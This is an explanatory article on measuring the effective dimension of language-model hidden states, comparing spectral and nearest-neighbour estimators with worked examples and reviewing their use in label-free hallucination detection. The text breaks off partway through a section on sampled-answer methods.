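# Effective dimensionality of activations as a label-free diagnostic of what a model is doing

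## What is the effective dimension of a model's activations, and why use it as a diagnostic?

The effective dimension of a neural network's activations is an estimate of how many directions the network's internal vectors spread over while it processes an input. It can be computed in several ways, and the result is usually not a whole number (7.3, for example) because some directions matter more than others. It appeals to researchers who want to monitor models because they can calculate it from the vectors alone, without first collecting examples of right and wrong outputs. This has led to the proposal that an unusually high or low value in a running model could serve as a warning, for instance that the model is about to make something up.

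### Hidden states and the activation matrix

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Since later tokens can't affect the vectors of earlier ones, only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text, and many studies keep only that one.

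Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, worked with four open models, each with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Such a model is small by 2026 standards, but it produces 32,768 hidden states, or about 134 million numbers, for a text of 1,024 tokens. An activation matrix is a table of these hidden states, normally from a single layer, with one hidden state per row. An effective dimension summarizes the table as one number.

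A hidden state made up of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point with 4,096 coordinates. A thousand such points could scatter in about a thousand independent directions, or they could all lie near a single line. If they lie near a line, one number per point, its position along the line, is enough to approximately determine all 4,096 coordinates. Two numbers are enough if the points lie near a plane, and ten if they lie near a ten-dimensional surface. Trained models seem to be closer to the ten-dimensional case. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated dimensions on the order of ten in five models with hidden states of this size.

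Real points may lie near a plane but never exactly on it, and a little noise in every coordinate is enough to raise the matrix's rank (its number of independent directions) to the maximum. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, give the example of two strongly correlated quantities, which form a long, thin cloud of points when plotted against each other. The rank is two, but the effective rank is slightly above one, which better matches the cloud's nearly one-dimensional shape.

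Curvature also complicates the measurement. One number is enough to locate a point along a coiled spring, but the coil extends in three directions. A measure that counts straight directions will give about three, while one based on distances between close neighbours will give about one. Neuroscientists call the first quantity embedding dimensionality and the second intrinsic dimensionality. The review *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) argues that intrinsic dimensionality reflects what information a brain area encodes, and embedding dimensionality reflects how the area processes it.

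Measures of effective dimension are older than language models. Roy and Vetterli (2007) came from signal processing, where engineers often tune parameters until a matrix loses rank. Rank changes in whole steps, so an optimizer has no slope to follow. They defined a version that varies smoothly and tried it on locating diffusing sources from tomographic measurements. In neuroscience the usual measure is the participation ratio. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues, 2026) reports the ratio for recordings of more than 8,000 neurons in mouse cortex, with smaller values when fewer of the recorded neurons are counted. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that small samples heavily bias the ratio, and applies a corrected version to brain recordings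 and a language model.

Using dimension as a diagnostic has a precedent in neuroscience. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* reports that the dimension of activity in monkeys' prefrontal cortex collapsed on the trials of a memory task that the animals got wrong. Most researchers who study false answers from language models expect the reverse, that errors go with higher dimension, so the general idea of dimension does not settle whether a high or a low value should count as a warning.

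### Which points go into the matrix

A dimension is a property of a set of points, and studies of language models choose the set in three different ways.

Some studies estimate the dimension from the activations of the tokens in a single text. Viswanathan and colleagues cut 2,244 documents to their first 1,024 tokens and made a separate estimate for each document at each layer. Short texts supply few points for this method. The team put the length needed for a reliable estimate at around 500 tokens, far longer than most questions people type into a chatbot.

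Other methods ask a model the same question several times. The answers differ because a model normally picks each next token partly at random. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, drew ten answers per question and kept one hidden state from each, that of the last token at the middle layer. They reasoned that these hidden states cluster when the model is confident, because its answers mean much the same thing, and scatter when it is indecisive. Their score is closely related to effective dimension. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, kept the set-up but used effective rank itself, which ranges from one to ten for ten hidden states. It describes the question as a whole, so it cannot show which of the ten answers is false, and it requires generating all ten.

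The remaining choice is to collect one hidden state from each of many prompts. Cheng and colleagues used the last token's hidden state from 10,000 passages of 20 tokens each, and obtained one dimension value per layer for the whole collection.

Effective rank describes a group of prompts, so it can't flag a single one. Suppose 500 prompts that contain a contradiction have an effective rank of 40, and 500 without one have an effective rank of 55. The difference may be real, and we may learn something from it about how the model handles contradictions. But a new prompt contributes only one hidden state, and a single point has no spread to measure. Adding it to either group barely changes that group's effective rank, whatever the prompt contains. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) calls the change in effective rank between types of conflict a "diagnostic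 signal", but the signal describes the types rather than individual prompts.

Measuring the dimension around one point gives a score for a single case, although the estimate still requires many prompts. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) places the hidden state of each answer among those of other answers from the same data set and estimates the dimension from the distances to its 500 nearest neighbours. Each answer gets its own score, but the score depends on the reference collection, which held 2,000 samples in the main experiments. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) also starts from local estimates but averages them over the data set, which gives a group score. Whether a claimed diagnostic can score a single case therefore depends on the stage at which it averages.

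Results from one choice of points do not carry over to another. The clearest evidence comes from two studies that shuffled the tokens of text and tested several of the same models. Viswanathan and colleagues measured the dimension within one text and found that shuffling raises it, with more thorough shuffling raising it further. Cheng and colleagues measured it across many prompts and found that shuffled text has a lower dimension than real text in the middle layers.

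Each result has a plausible explanation. The tokens of a coherent text share a subject, so their hidden states overlap, and shuffling breaks the overlap. Across a corpus, Cheng and colleagues take the higher dimension of real text as a sign of linguistic processing, because coherent passages give a model more features to extract and so can differ from each other in more ways. Untrained models lack the peak in dimension, which fits that reading. Viswanathan and colleagues then measured dimension both within a text and across a corpus in one model, Llama 3 8B, and shuffling again had opposite effects on the two measurements.

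The same thing happens with surprisal, a measure of how low a probability a model gave the tokens that actually came next. For the model OPT-6.7B, Viswanathan and colleagues report rank correlations of about 0.7 between surprisal and the dimension of single texts. The correlations they collect from earlier work on whole data sets are 0.51, 0.13 and −0.46, the last from a mixture of models and with weak statistical support. Someone who inferred from the single-text results that high dimension means high surprisal could therefore get the direction wrong in the setting that gave −0.46.

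### Four proposed uses

The most researched use is detecting uncertainty. A wide spread of hidden states would indicate that a model does not know the answer and may be about to hallucinate, meaning to produce fluent output that is false or unsupported by the evidence it was given. A second proposed use is detecting conflict, because a contradiction in the information a model has to reconcile would change the number of directions its hidden states occupy. Memorized data is expected to have low dimension. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) links low-dimensional sequences to easier memorization, and *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) compares the dimension around a point in what the model has learned with the dimension of the true data there. Abnormal inputs, such as prompts written to defeat a model's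 safety training, might also push hidden states into regions of unusual dimension. Yin and colleagues trace this idea to 2018 work on doctored images.

All four need access to the hidden states, so outside researchers can test them only on models whose weights are public.

### Probes, labels and how to grade a score

The main alternative to these scores is the probe, a small classifier trained on labelled hidden states. To build one for hallucination, a researcher collects answers, marks each true or false, and fits a rule that separates the two groups of hidden states. A good probe also needs controls to show whether its accuracy reflects what the hidden states encode. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models to predict a word's grammatical features and dictionary form, and trained identical probes on random labels as a control. In early layers,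 the probes for dictionary forms were right 80 to 100 per cent of the time but hardly beat the control, so little of their accuracy came from what the layer encodes.

Labels cost money and time. The trained classifier that Yin and colleagues used for comparison needed 3,000 labeled answers for each data set, half true and half false. They also argue that the direction separating true from false shifts with the task, the layer and the style of the prompt, so each new application would need new labels. If a model answers a question that no person has worked out, nobody can label the answer, and a monitor that needs no labels looks very attractive.

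A score is label-free if computing it requires no examples marked right or wrong, though choosing how to interpret it may still require judgment. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) proposes a "label-free" measure of healthy reasoning that uses only internal representations. Its formula lowers the score as the dimension during inference rises, which reflects a prior decision that a higher dimension is unhealthy. Dimensions can also be used as inputs to a method that does need labels. Viswanathan and colleagues fed the dimensions at all layers to a classifier trained on prompts labelled malicious or harmless, so their detector is not label-free.

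Probes and dimension scores also detect different things. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) finds that factual and hallucinated hidden states differ mainly in their means, along one direction that accounts for less than 3% of the total variance. A probe can learn that direction, but a dimension score discards it because shifting all the points together doesn't change the distances between them. Roy and Vetterli prove that rotating the points doesn't change their effective rank either. If most of the useful information is in the points' position, a measure of their spread is at a disadvantage.

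Researchers mostly compare detectors by their AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three hallucinated answers have scores of 7, 5 and 3, and two correct answers have scores of 4 and 2. Of the six ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one, the hallucinated answer has the higher score in five (the exception is 3 against 4), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Wang and colleagues chose AUROC because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, which lets them compare an effective rank between one and ten with a probability between zero and one. For the same reason, it doesn't show what score should trigger an alarm.

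Measuring the AUROC of a label-free score still requires data with answers labelled as correct or incorrect. A score that ranks every pair backwards has an AUROC of 0, and reversing its sign would make it perfect, but a researcher needs the labels to discover this. Wang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both labelled answers by a rule of thumb, counting an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer.

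## How is the dimension computed, and do the measures agree?

Researchers estimate effective dimension in two main ways. Spectral measures calculate how much a set of hidden states varies along each of several perpendicular directions and combine those amounts into one number. Neighbour-based estimates use only the distances from each hidden state to its nearest neighbours. The two approaches can give very different answers on the same data, as can two spectral measures, so a reported dimension is hard to interpret without its formula.

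### From hidden states to a spectrum

Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, sets out the usual procedure for the participation ratio. For each combination of model and test, Vera ran 200 reasoning problems through the model and kept one hidden state from each, at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer began. These form an activation matrix with 200 rows. The next step is centring, which means subtracting from each column its average, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. The centred matrix X, with N rows, then gives the covariance matrix

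C = XᵀX / (N − 1)

whose entries record how each pair of coordinates varies together.

The eigenvalues of C, written λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, are the variances of the points along perpendicular directions called principal components. The first component is the direction in which the points vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation. One can instead compute the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of X directly, without forming C. They carry the same information, because each squared singular value is N − 1 times the matching eigenvalue. The factor N − 1 cancels in any measure built from ratios, but such a measure can still change depending on whether it uses the singular values or their squares, which causes some of the disagreements below.

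After centring, 200 points can vary in at most 199 directions, however many coordinates they have, so no spectral measure in Vera's study could have exceeded 199. Having few points also reduces the computation needed. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hallucination detector that uses the tokens of one text and works from a table of dot products between pairs of hidden states. For a text of 200 tokens, this table is 200 by 200, whereas the covariance matrix might be 4,096 by 4,096. The two have the same non-zero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor, if both are computed from the same matrix of hidden states.

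A toy example with eight hidden states of three coordinates each is enough to compare the measures. The first coordinate is 2.83 or −2.83, the second and third are each 1 or −1, and every combination occurs once, so the points are the corners of a box centred on zero. The variances are 8, 1 and 1 (dividing by 8 instead of 7, to keep the numbers round), and these are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

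### Counting the directions

In a tutorial, Del Giudice (2020) defines effective dimensionality as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance in each. A cloud of points that spreads equally in three perpendicular directions and no others should therefore have a dimension of three. It is harder to assign a dimension when the variances are uneven, such as 8, 1 and 1.

Numerical rank is the number of singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest one. In the example, the singular values are in the proportions 1, 0.35 and 0.35, so a cutoff of one third gives a numerical rank of 3 and a cutoff of one half gives 1. Raimondi and colleagues show that a cutoff on the singular values is equivalent to its square on the eigenvalues. Applying the one-third cutoff to the eigenvalues by mistake would give a rank of 1, because the two smaller eigenvalues are each an eighth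 of the largest.

Another common measure is the number of principal components needed to reach 90% of the total variance. The first component of the box holds 80% and the second brings the total to exactly 90%, so the count is 2. It would be 1 for a target of 80% and 3 for 95%. This measure also doesn't quite fit Del Giudice's definition, since it gives 18 for a cloud with equal variance in 20 directions.

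The remaining measures need no cutoff. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. For centred data, this equals the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, which here is 10/8, or 1.25. Stable rank depends only on the total variance and the largest eigenvalue, so it would be the same whether the remaining variance of 2 lay in one direction or in fifty.

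The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For the box, the participation ratio is 100/66, or about 1.52. If you independently draw two directions at random, choosing each direction with probability equal to its share of the variance, they match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. The participation ratio is one divided by that probability. With n directions of equal variance, the two draws would match one time in n, so the ratio would be n.

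Effective rank uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is divided. Roy and Vetterli divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares p₁, p₂, …, and define

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

The singular values of the box have shares of about 0.586, 0.207 and 0.207, which give an entropy of 0.965 and an effective rank of about 2.63. Many researchers use shares of the eigenvalues instead. These are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.639 and an effective rank of about 1.89. The first result is higher because singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues, and taking square roots reduces the largest value's share, which makes the spectrum more even.

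Roy and Vetterli prove that effective rank lies between one and the ordinary rank, and that it equals the ordinary rank only if all the non-zero singular values are the same. Among the smooth measures of a centred matrix, stable rank is always the smallest, followed by the participation ratio, effective rank from eigenvalues and effective rank from singular values. All four are equal when the non-zero singular values are the same.

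### Volume instead of a count

The log-determinant, which often appears alongside these measures, is the logarithm of the product of the eigenvalues. For the box, it is ln(8 × 1 × 1), or 2.08. The product is the square of a volume (here 2.83 × 1 × 1), so the log-determinant measures how big the cloud is rather than counting its directions. Multiplying every coordinate by 10 adds 13.8 to the log-determinant but leaves all the counts unchanged. A cloud with variances 2, 2 and 2 has the same log-determinant as the box, though it spreads evenly over three directions.

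Chen and colleagues use a log-determinant in EigenScore, their measure of how much several sampled answers disagree. They justify it by noting that, for points with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the differential entropy of the points' positions is half the log-determinant of the covariance matrix plus a constant. Effective rank instead uses the entropy of the shares in the spectrum, so it doesn't depend on the size of the cloud of points.

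A direction with no spread would make the log-determinant minus infinity. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues add 0.001 to every eigenvalue, so such a direction contributes ln 0.001, or −6.9. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses base-10 logarithms in its version of EigenScore, so the same term becomes −3. *OpenHalDet* also averages the hidden states of all the generated tokens, by default in the last layer, whereas Chen and colleagues use the last token's hidden state in the middle layer. Raw EigenScores from the two implementations are therefore not comparable. Another detector, LLM-Check, applies an average log-determinant to the tokens of a single answer, according to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025).

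### What happens when the mean stays in

Some methods skip the centring step, which can change the result considerably. Suppose each of the eight corner points also has a fourth coordinate equal to 10. The points do not vary in this coordinate, so centring removes it and the spectrum is still 8, 1, 1. Without centring, the spectrum becomes 100, 8, 1, 1, and the largest singular value reflects the points' average position rather than their spread.

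| Measure | Box: 8, 1, 1 | Equal spread: 2, 2, 2 | Box with the mean left in: 100, 8, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank, cutoff one half | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Numerical rank, cutoff one third | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Components for 90% of the total | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Stable rank | 1.25 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Participation ratio | 1.52 | 3 | 1.20 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalues | 1.89 | 3 | 1.44 |
| Effective rank, singular values | 2.63 | 3 | 2.57 |
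| Log-determinant | 2.08 | 2.08 | 6.68 |

Most of the dimension counts fall towards one. Effective rank computed from singular values hardly changes, but only because the mean has two effects that nearly cancel. It dominates the spectrum, which lowers the effective rank, and it adds a fourth direction, which raises it.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which examines how similar language models' open-ended answers are, reports the effect in real embeddings. Its main figures use centred data. Without centring, the mean direction dominated the spectrum and the values were smaller, but every prompt phrasing compared with a baseline still scored higher than the baseline.

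The D-Score is a numerical rank of an uncentred matrix, and Raimondi and colleagues list a centred version as future work. Wang and colleagues also leave the mean in when they compute the effective rank of several answers. EigenScore's formula has a centring matrix, but it subtracts the average of each answer vector's own coordinates rather than the mean across answers, so any direction that all the answers share remains.

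Centring can mislead when the vectors come from repeated answers to one question. If ten answers have almost identical hidden states, centring removes what they share and leaves only tiny random differences, which are spread about equally over nine directions. The centred effective rank is then close to nine, although the model gave the same answer ten times. Without centring, there is one large singular value and nine tiny ones, so the effective rank is close to one. Wang and colleagues note that their effective rank reaches its maximum only when the answers' vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, so it measures how much the vectors' directions from the origin differ.

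*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) lists properties that any sensible estimator of dimension should have, including that its result stays the same when all the points are shifted, rotated or rescaled. Stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank meet these three conditions if the data are centred. Without centring, their results change when the points are shifted, and the log-determinant changes when they are rescaled. A score that fails one of these conditions can still be useful as a warning. For example, if what matters is how far apart ten answers are, the most relevant fact is the size of the cloud of points, which a scale-invariant measure ignores.

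### One name, several formulas

The term "effective rank" has at least four meanings in recent work on language models. Wang and colleagues follow Roy and Vetterli and use singular values. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) cites the same definition but uses covariance eigenvalues. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) uses the term for total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is the stable rank. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses it for the number of components that hold 95% of the total, and computes it on gradients. For the box, these four definitions give 2.63, 1.89, 1.25 and 3, respectively.

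Both entropy versions can be called effective rank. Roy and Vetterli define it for any matrix, and the singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so the versions differ only in which matrix goes into the formula. However, Roy and Vetterli interpret effective rank as the average number of coefficients needed to represent a random vector, and their argument uses shares of variance, which favours the eigenvalue version. For data with variances 8, 1 and 1, that version gives 1.89.

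These differences would matter little if all the measures ranked data sets in the same order. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* finds that participation ratio and effective rank often agree on whether dimensionality is higher or lower, because both rise as a spectrum becomes more even. It adds that they can differ in size when the spectrum has a heavy tail, meaning many weak directions that together hold a lot of variance, because effective rank is based on entropy, which is more sensitive to the tail.

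With a heavy tail, the measures can even disagree about which of two clouds has the higher dimension. Suppose one cloud has 80% of its variance in a single direction and the other 20% spread evenly over 100 weak ones, while a second cloud has its variance split equally among five directions. Every measure gives 5 for the second cloud. For the first, the stable rank is 1.25, the participation ratio 1.56 and the effective rank from eigenvalues 4.1, but the effective rank from singular values is about 73, and it takes 51 components to reach 90% of the variance. A diagnostic that treats high dimension as a warning would therefore flag different clouds depending on the measure.

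Reporting more than one measure is an easy safeguard. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), for example, computes both the participation ratio of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and the number of components needed to explain 95% and 99% of the variance.

### Why a curved surface has two dimensions

All the measures so far count straight directions, so they can overestimate the intrinsic dimension of curved data, such as the coiled spring mentioned earlier. The usual test case is the Swiss roll, a rolled-up flat sheet that has an intrinsic dimension of two but extends in three directions.

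The gap can be much larger. For example, a single dial could control a row of 100 lamps, fading each one out as the next fades in. The dial's position determines all 100 brightness values, so the possible lists of values form a one-dimensional curve. But the curve approaches each of the 100 axes in turn, so no flat surface with far fewer than 100 dimensions comes close to containing it.

*Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Gomtsyan, Mokrov and colleagues, 2019) compared principal component analysis, which counts straight directions, with neighbour-based estimates on data sets of 1,000 artificial points. For a helix, a spring-shaped curve, principal component analysis gave 3 dimensions and a standard neighbour-based estimate gave 1. For the Swiss roll, the same two methods gave 3 and 2. For a set of 4,096-pixel images of an artificial face, they gave 10 and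 4, while experts put the dimension at 3.

A neighbour-based estimate can be higher than the participation ratio. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, tested their estimator on a five-dimensional Gaussian cloud and made its coordinates more and more correlated, which stretches the cloud along one direction. The estimate did not drop until the correlation was very close to one. The participation ratio falls much sooner. At a correlation of 0.5, one eigenvalue is 3 and the other four are 0.5, and the ratio has already fallen from 5 to 2.5. The neighbour-based estimate stays high because it uses only near neighbours, and at that scale the stretched cloud still extends in all five directions.

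### The nearest-neighbour estimate, step by step

Levina and Bickel's estimator calculates the dimension m from the observed distances between points, using how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach on a line, quadruples it on a plane, and multiplies it by 2 to the power m in m dimensions.

1. Choose a point and a radius R around it. Assume that within this radius the surface is flat and the points have a constant density f. The expected number of neighbours within distance t is then f·V·tᵐ, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions.

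2. Treat the neighbours as random arrivals as t grows from 0 to R (a Poisson process). They arrive at the rate f·V·m·tᵐ⁻¹, the derivative of the expected number.

3. Suppose N neighbours turn up, at distances T₁, T₂, …, T_N. Their log-likelihood, which measures how well a given m and f explain the distances, is the sum of the logarithms of the rate at each distance, minus the expected total f·V·Rᵐ.

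4. Find the best density for any given m. It is the one that makes the expected total equal to the observed number N. Substituting it removes f and V, and apart from terms without m, what remains is N ln m − m × [ln(R/T₁) + … + ln(R/T_N)].

5. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the estimate, m = N / [ln(R/T₁) + … + ln(R/T_N)].

In practice it is easier to fix the number of neighbours, k, and let R be the distance to the k-th. The other k − 1 then lie inside, and the estimate is

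m = (k − 1) / [ln(T_k/T₁) + … + ln(T_k/T_{k−1})]

Suppose a point's four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0. The three logarithms are ln(2.0/1.0) = 0.693, ln(2.0/1.4) = 0.357 and ln(2.0/1.7) = 0.163, which add up to 1.212. The estimated dimension is 3/1.212, or about 2.5. If the distances are 1.80, 1.90, 1.95 and 2.00 instead, the sum is only 0.182 and the estimate is 16.5. In a high-dimensional space, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the neighbours lie at nearly the same distance from the point.

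Four neighbours are far too few for a reliable estimate. Levina and Bickel show that dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 inside the average removes the bias in large samples, which would lower the first estimate from 2.5 to 1.6. They also give the variance of the corrected estimate as m²/(k − 3), so with k = 4 the typical error is as large as the dimension itself. Using more neighbours reduces this error but makes it less accurate to assume that the surface is flat and the density constant. In their simulations the estimate was too high for very small k and too low for large k, more so in high dimensions. They chose to average the estimates over all the points in the data set and over k from 10 to 20, which gave 2.1 for the Swiss roll.

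Yin and colleagues do not average over points. They use 500 neighbours, a quarter of the collection, so their estimate is not very local. Their estimates fell from about 30 to 6 as they added neighbours, and hallucination detection worked best when the neighbourhood included nearly the whole collection. The score may therefore detect hallucinations for reasons other than the local dimension it is supposed to estimate.

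### TwoNN and the problem of scale

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, went to the other extreme and used only two neighbours per point. Their estimator, TwoNN, is one of the most common in work on neural networks. For each point it takes the ratio μ of the distance to the second neighbour to the distance to the first. If the density is constant out to the second neighbour, the proportion of points with a ratio below μ is

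F(μ) = 1 − μ⁻ᵈ

where d is the dimension. The density itself has dropped out. Half of the ratios should be below 2 on a line, below 1.41 on a plane and below 1.07 in ten dimensions.

Rearranging the formula gives −ln(1 − F(μ)) = d ln μ, a straight line through the origin with slope d. To estimate d, one computes the ratio μ for every point, sorts the ratios to find the proportion F(μ) below each one, plots −ln(1 − F(μ)) against ln μ and fits a line. Unlike Levina and Bickel's formula, this gives one value for the whole data set.

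Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 from 2,500 points on a Swiss roll. Their first estimate for a 20-dimensional distribution with extreme outliers was 6.05. Dropping the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised it to 22.16, which shows how much a few points can affect the fit. They made this trimming part of the method, and it barely affected the results for the two better-behaved data sets.

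The estimated dimension also depends on the scale at which it is measured. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 of the points, neighbours were far apart compared with the noise, and the estimate was 2. With more points, neighbours were closer together, so the noise raised the estimate. Facco and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation on subsets of different sizes and look for a range over which the estimate stays flat. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours. Its estimator, Gride, is more robust to noise and can track the dimension across scales without discarding data.

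Larger neighbourhoods bring back the problem of curvature. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) calls this the noise-curvature dilemma, because a neighbourhood must be small enough for the surface to look flat but large enough that noise does not dominate. More data will not necessarily help. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) remarks that users have little guidance on how to apply the many available estimators reliably.

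Both TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimate also assume that the points are independent random draws. *IdEst* (2026) placed points at even intervals along a helix, and neither method recovered the correct dimension of one. The TwoNN estimate went to infinity as the number of points grew, because each point has a neighbour on either side at almost the same distance. The ratio of the two distances is then close to 1, as it would be in a space of very high dimension. The hidden states of a text are not independent draws either, since each one depends on the tokens before it.

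### The GeoMLE correction

Gomtsyan and colleagues proposed GeoMLE to correct the bias from curvature and uneven density. They reasoned that the error of the Levina–Bickel estimate shrinks with the radius of the neighbourhood and would vanish at a radius of zero. No neighbours exist at that radius, so they extrapolate. For each point, they compute the estimate on many random resamples of the data, varying the number of neighbours k, and record the average estimate and average radius for each k. They then fit a quadratic curve to the estimates as a function of the radius, giving more weight to the stable ones, and take its value at zero.

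The correction made estimates much more accurate on some artificial data. For a 50-dimensional Gaussian cloud of 1,000 points, the uncorrected method gave 27 and GeoMLE gave 50. GeoMLE was the most accurate of the six methods compared on more than 80% of 45 artificial data sets. But the correction can also make estimates less accurate. On the Swiss roll, which is two-dimensional, GeoMLE gave 2.6 and the uncorrected method gave 2.0. On a set of spoken letters, which experts put at 16 to 22 dimensions, GeoMLE gave 25.0 and the uncorrected method gave 16.9.

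### A check on data of known dimension

Nobody knows the true dimension of a language model's hidden states, so estimators have to be tested on artificial data of known dimension. Yin and colleagues did this before using local dimension to detect hallucinations. They generated 1,000 points in a space of 4,096 coordinates, the size of the hidden states they planned to study, from a sphere of dimension 10 and a Gaussian distribution of dimension 20, each with and without noise. They compared TwoNN, the Levina–Bickel estimate, GeoMLE and an older method based on graphs of nearest neighbours, and also applied all four to real answers from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

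| Data | True dimension | TwoNN | Neighbour graph | Levina–Bickel | GeoMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 8.78 | 4 | 8.63 | 8.65 |
| Sphere with noise | 10 | 13.97 | 4 | 11.45 | 9.64 |
| Gaussian | 20 | 17.54 | 9 | 15.54 | 20.33 |
| Gaussian with noise | 20 | 17.81 | 2 | 15.72 | 22.36 |
| TriviaQA, true answers | unknown | 10.10 | 5 | 9.37 | 8.68 |
| TriviaQA, false answers | unknown | 15.45 | 10 | 12.43 | 11.97 |

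The neighbour-graph method was far off in every test. GeoMLE had the smallest average error, about 1.1, compared with 2.5 for TwoNN and 2.9 for Levina–Bickel, though TwoNN was slightly more accurate than GeoMLE on the sphere without noise and the Gaussian with noise. Other work also reports underestimates. Levina and Bickel describe a downward bias in high dimensions as a problem all dimension estimators share, and Hadfield found that TwoNN underestimates on artificial data.

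Yin and colleagues argue that such errors matter little for comparing answers, and their results partly support this. All four methods gave false TriviaQA answers a higher dimension than true ones. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, the neighbour-graph method gave no reasonable estimate, but the other three again gave false answers a higher dimension, with smaller gaps of 1.6 to 2.1.

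The argument holds only if the bias is the same for both groups, and the results on artificial data give reason to doubt that. Adding noise to the sphere raised the TwoNN estimate by 5.2 without changing the sphere's dimension. The same estimator gave a gap of 5.4 between true and false answers on TriviaQA. For Levina–Bickel, the noise changed the estimate by 2.8 and the gap was 3.1. If the hidden states of false answers were noisier, these estimators could show the same gap with no difference in the underlying dimension. The objection is weaker for GeoMLE, because the noise changed its estimate by 1.0 and the gap was 3.3.

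In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte (2026) argues from theory and experiments that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations. If so, the published estimates still reflect something about the hidden states, but other properties of the data may be driving them. A reproducible difference in estimates between two groups of answers may therefore not be a difference in dimension.

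## Does spread across several sampled answers reveal uncertainty?

When a model generates about ten answers to the same question, a wide spread among their hidden states suggests that the model is uncertain. In tests on short factual questions, this spread predicts errors with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.85. Simpler checks of whether the answers agree do about as well, and no measure of spread can detect an error that the model repeats in every answer.

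### EigenScore

The approach began with EigenScore, the log-determinant measure that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. For K sampled answers, they build a K by K table of dot products between the answers' vectors, find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_K, and compute

EigenScore = [ln(λ₁ + 0.001) + … + ln(λ_K + 0.001)] / K

If ten answers all have the same vector, nine of the eigenvalues are zero and the score is very low. Each additional independent direction among the vectors makes one more eigenvalue nonzero and raises the score.

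Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on LLaMA and OPT models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their most informative comparison is with lexical similarity, which measures how much the answers' wording overlaps and needs no hidden states. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.815 for LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.749 for lexical similarity. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, both had about 0.83, and a score based only on the answer's token probabilities did slightly better. The hidden states therefore helped most where the model could phrase an answer in several ways.

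Hidden states from layers near the middle worked much better than those from the first or last layers, and the last token's hidden state worked better than an average over all tokens. Sampling more answers helped, up to about 15.

### The effective-rank method

Wang and colleagues kept the sampling but replaced the log-determinant with the effective rank of the ten middle-layer vectors, computed from their singular values without centring. They treat a high value as a warning that the model may be uncertain. They sampled the answers at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens).

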